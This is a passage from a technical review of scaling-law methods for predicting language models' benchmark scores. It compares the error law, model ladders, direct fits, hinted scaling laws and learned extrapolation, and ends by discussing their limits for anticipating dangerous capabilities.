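| HellaSwag | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| ARC-Easy | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBook QA | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |

For a model that gets 35% of HellaSwag items wrong, a relative error of 80% would be a miss of 28 percentage points, which would make the prediction useless.

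Fitting to more data did not reliably improve predictions. Adding the 1.4-billion-parameter run to the RefinedWeb fit raised the HellaSwag prediction error from 6.52% to 81.96%, and adding it to the C4 fit raised the ARC-Easy prediction error from 0.92% to 28.96%. When three constants are fitted to six points, one unusual score can change the whole curve.

The average is more predictable because departures from the trend partly cancel. If a model does 10 points better than expected on one task and 10 points worse on another, its average on the two is as expected. If the departures on 17 tasks were independent and similar in size, the average would depart from its trend by only about a quarter as much. Averaging also smooths out differences in the shape of the curves. Error on ARC-Easy follows the exponential curve, while error on a BIG-bench set of computer science problems drops in a step.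 Several steps at different losses average to a nearly smooth slope. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed the 46 tasks and found regular scaling in only 39% of them.

Forecast errors on individual tasks can cancel out, so a forecast of the average can be accurate even when the forecast for every task in it is far off. Such a forecast helps a developer who wants a general measure of quality, but not one who needs a model to be good at a particular task.

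### Why each training dataset needs its own law

In the table above, the C4 model has the lowest predicted loss, about 0.17 nats below the RedPajama model, but its predicted benchmark error is no lower. This is probably because the loss is measured on C4 text. Training on C4 makes a model especially good at predicting that kind of text, but not equally good at answering questions. Putting the C4 model's loss into the RedPajama error law would give an error of 43%, about five points too low. Gadre and colleagues therefore fitted the error law separately for each dataset.

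Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which parts of a training recipe affect the relationship between loss and benchmark performance. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one factor at a time. Changing the training data shifted the relationship substantially. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost no difference.

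Four of their models show the pattern. Each had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, either from C4 or from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. Validation loss is an average over five text datasets, and benchmark loss is the average loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks.

| Model | Training data | Validation loss | Benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417M | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
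| Mamba, 421M | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama, 417M | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, 421M | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |

The two Llama models have the same validation loss, but their benchmark losses differ by 0.74 nats. Most of that difference comes from MMLU, where educational text presumably helps most. On HellaSwag, the C4 model is slightly better. The two architectures differ by only 0.03 nats when both are trained on C4 and by 0.16 when both are trained on FineWeb-Edu.

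This is good evidence that equal loss means roughly equal capability only when the training data are the same. It is less direct evidence for the error law, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers rather than the share of questions answered correctly. They also trained their own models on no more than about 20 tokens per parameter, so the results are weak evidence about heavy over-training. The testbed of Gadre and colleagues includes heavily over-trained models, and its small models followed a common curve for each dataset at multipliers up to 640.

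Even a change in the proportions of the training data can require a new fit. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same web text, code and mathematics sources. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They argue that average loss weights every token equally, although some tokens depend much more than others on the abilities a benchmark tests.

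A developer comparing datasets therefore cannot just choose the one that gives the lowest loss on some standard text. The choice of text can even reverse the comparison. In their reanalysis, Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, than models trained on C4 with the same loss on C4 text, but did worse when the loss was measured on program code. Comparing datasets by predicted benchmark error avoids this problem, but it requires a separate set of fitting runs for each dataset.

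## Predicting single benchmarks before training

Taken one at a time, most of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues tested do not follow the error law. In their reanalysis, Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to the law's curve on 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- Inverse: scores get worse as loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction, for example rising and then falling.
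- Noisy: scores improve, but too erratically to extrapolate.
- Trendless: scores show no relationship to loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stay flat and then climb steeply.

Even a regular curve may hold for only one set-up. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama follow the same curve when loss is measured on C4 text. When loss is measured on program code, the C4 models score much higher at the same loss, presumably because C4 contains little code. The same change from C4 text to code reverses the comparison on CoQA.

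Whether a trend appears also depends on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared the original results with 200 checkpoints from another project, which had used some of the same training data and benchmarks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, changed direction in the original study but followed a clean curve in the other project, which offered more answer options per question. Scores on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the original study but not in the other project, because the other project's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show.

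The BoolQ result suggests that the 39% figure depends partly on the models as well as the tasks. The models were probably guessing on many of the 29 tasks that the original study left out of its main average, and guessing produces trendless or noisy scores regardless of how larger models perform. A developer still cannot tell from a flat curve whether it will stay flat.

The reanalysis also does not contradict the original claim, which was about averages across benchmarks. Gadre and colleagues themselves reported large errors on single benchmarks and left predicting them as an open problem.

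### Model ladders

Developers had already forecast a few individual scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the first systematic method. The method still predicts in two stages, but it replaces loss on general text with a task loss. This is the negative log-probability that a model assigns to the correct answer given the question, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

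They fitted two formulas for each task:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Acc = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The prediction uses two fitted functions. The first is the Chinchilla formula applied to task loss. The second maps that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which runs from chance accuracy at high loss to a ceiling at low loss. Both were fitted using a "ladder" of 16 small models, which combined four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters with four training lengths from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The loss formula was fitted to the 16 finished models, and the accuracy curve to about 1,400 checkpoints saved during training.

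The targets were two heavily over-trained OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens and one with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The ladder took 1% of the compute of both targets combined, or 3.2% of that of the smaller one alone. The 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. The table shows how accurate the forecasts for this model were. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the miss as a share of the model's error rate, as Gadre and colleagues did.

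| Benchmark | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Miss relative to accuracy | Miss relative to error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | 2.7% | 4% |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.5% | 13% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 4.7% | 14% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 7% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | 11.4% | 78% |
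| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | 17.5% | 31% |

Four of the eight forecasts were within about two points. For HellaSwag, this is a big improvement on Gadre and colleagues, who missed the error rate by 26% to 82% over a much shorter extrapolation. But on ARC-Easy, the ladder did worse than the older method, which missed the error rate by 5% to 29%. The ladder's forecast was off by ten points, which is 11% of the model's accuracy, and it implied nearly twice as many wrong answers as the model gave.

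Bhagia and colleagues note that scores on the two ARC sets vary a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. But variation in the final checkpoints is unlikely to be the main cause of the misses, because the forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model were also too low, by 8 and 10 points. The loss formula predicted too high a task loss, and the accuracy curve gave too low a score even when given the true loss, so the two errors added up. On ARC-Challenge, the curve alone gave a forecast 5.5% too low for the larger model, compared with 17.5% for the full procedure.

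The recipe also applies only when a model is scored by which answer text it finds most probable. In many tests, the model instead sees the options and must answer with a letter. Models can handle this format only once they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of small models can't be used to predict performance on it. Bhagia and colleagues also left out BoolQ and Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, because the ladder models did not improve steadily on them.

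### Skipping the loss

If errors add up across two fits, a single fit might do better. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. For models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, they predicted accuracy Q directly from compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. The formula has only two constants and produces an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, where Q is the score, a model family that starts at 5% rises to 22%, 47%, 69% and then 83%, so the gains grow at first and shrink later.

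The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict benchmark scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The mean relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method.

Krajewski and colleagues present these figures as averages over all their benchmarks, but 2.0% matches the average of just five multiple-choice tasks in their task-by-task results. Over all twelve tasks, the direct law's error was 4.7%. Its largest absolute error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The two-stage methods in the comparison used task losses, as the model ladders do, so the result does not show that a direct fit would beat Gadre and colleagues' law for average error.

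These results do not show that the direct law predicts better than model ladders, which estimate task loss first and then accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy in one step and found that going through task loss worked better on MMLU and HellaSwag. Their HellaSwag forecasts missed by 1.2 and 2.1 points, while the direct law missed by 3.0 points over a far shorter extrapolation. The models and training data differed, so these errors are not directly comparable. But the direct law was extrapolated by only a factor of 6.7 in compute, so there is little evidence that it would hold for a run 100 times larger than any in the fit.

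To handle over-training, Krajewski and colleagues replaced compute with parameters and tokens:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The study held out every run at 160 tokens per parameter, its highest multiplier, along with its largest runs. The mean relative error on these was 6.4%, or 1.8 points. This is useful evidence that over-training affects single benchmarks smoothly, but many released models go well beyond 160 tokens per parameter. Both formulas assume that unlimited scale would bring perfect accuracy, which mislabelled questions can prevent. An appendix gives a version with a lower maximum accuracy.

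Researchers cannot fit the direct law when every small model scores near zero. This happens on hard benchmarks, which developers would most like to forecast. Krajewski and colleagues dropped all runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those runs' scores were too noisy.

### Giving small models hints

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford (2026) found a way to get information from models that fail a benchmark. They made each benchmark easier by an adjustable amount, called the hint level H, and measured how accuracy rose with H. H = 0 is the original benchmark.

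They tried three kinds of hint. Truncation puts the start of a correct solution in the prompt. Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden. At each token, logit mixing adds H times a stronger "teacher" model's scores for the possible next tokens to the small model's scores, then samples from the total.

Their main tests used Delphi, a series of models trained on one recipe with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, Delphi models score close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of a solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scores above 7%. More help therefore moves the rising part of the curve to smaller models, and this is what makes a forecast possible. One law covers both variables:

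Acc = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃))

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A is the ceiling, B is the lower end of the S-curve, and F is a floor for models that can barely solve anything. Because the formula adds the terms for c and H, one unit of hint has the same effect as β₂/β₁ orders of magnitude of compute. The results of small models with hints therefore trace the curve that larger models should follow without hints. To forecast the largest Delphi model, the researchers fitted the six constants to small models at all hint levels, then set c to 23 and H to zero.

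That model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The hinted forecast came within 3 points of this score using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the target's compute. A standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when it included models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs.

The main forecast used logit mixing, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the full solution in the teacher's prompt. Forecasts from partial solutions alone were less reliable. Under truncation, Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% even when given the entire solution except the answer. When truncation and masking were used for long extrapolations, one method's forecasts were much too high and the other's much too low, so van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the two.

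Averaging worked well for the models in the study that had gone through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. A standard fit to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model scored 12%, and the forecast that used hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

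The Delphi result also depended on training several copies of most models from different random starting points. With one copy per compute budget, the mean error over nine sets of fitting runs rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method needs a correct solution with readable reasoning for every problem, and logit mixing needs a capable teacher that shares the small model's tokenizer. Forecasts were poor when van Adrichem and colleagues used a model from within each post-trained family as the teacher. Delphi was the only series in the study built for scaling research, so the evidence for the thousandfold extrapolation comes from one target model on one benchmark.

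### Learning the shape of the curve

All of these methods assume a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small neural network to extrapolate accuracy curves. The network learned from 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. Its inputs are a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities that model assigns to individual tokens of validation text. Its mean error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped curve fitted to average loss, even though the curve received the true future loss. The network's 80% prediction ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

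However, the network needs data from the first 20% of the target model's run, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start the run, only whether to stop it early. A fifth of a large run also takes far more compute than training a ladder of small models.

### Anticipating dangerous capabilities

Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. A team would choose a score Q that signals danger and solve for the compute C at which a model reaches it, which under the direct law is C = (A/(−ln Q))^(1/α). In the earlier example, where tenfold compute halves −ln Q, a five-point error in the score near the steepest part of the curve shifts the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.6, which would be accurate enough to give useful warning.

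None of these studies tested such a forecast on a dangerous capability. Hints could also be used on tasks that require many actions, for example by replaying part of a successful cyberattack and letting the model finish it, but van Adrichem and colleagues leave this to future work. They estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000. Small models would be cheaper to run, but a forecast needs many attempts at many hint levels.

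Post-training is a further obstacle because it can greatly change a model's abilities without changing its pre-training loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that loss on web text was a poor guide to the ranking of 18 reasoning models, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. The average was 0.81 for measures of how well each model predicted the tokens of expert solutions.

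One response is to forecast the best score that post-training can reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of post-trained models to estimate, for each level of pre-training compute, the score that 98% of models fall below. This suits a safety team, which cares more about what a skilled user could get out of a model than about the typical result. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimate was 54% on hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

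Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the boundary held for models released later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics the boundary kept rising, so a forecast from older models would have been too low. The later models came from the next three-month period, and the researchers compared only models within the range of compute they had already seen. The test shows that the boundary was fairly stable over time, but not that it extends to larger models.

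Changes to the pre-training recipe cause a similar problem, because a scaling law describes only the recipe used in the runs it was fitted to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, and estimates that it has since fallen 16- to 60-fold a year when post-training is included. Even at the threefold rate, a danger threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would fall to about 10²⁵ in two years, a much larger change than the factor of 1.6 from a five-point forecasting error.

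A team cannot always correct for this by multiplying by a constant. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some changes help little in small models and much more in large ones. For example, a hypothetical new architecture might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. It is safest to train a new ladder whenever the recipe changes, but even then the small models may show only a little of the benefit.

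Another approach is to extrapolate performance from models' release dates, so that the trend includes past improvements in training recipes. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) projects the best models' Elo ratings, which measure relative strength, and converts them into benchmark scores. But such forecasts can be wrong if the pace of improvement changes. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

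Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published those figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Researchers cannot predict a capability by forecasting benchmark scores if no benchmark measures it.
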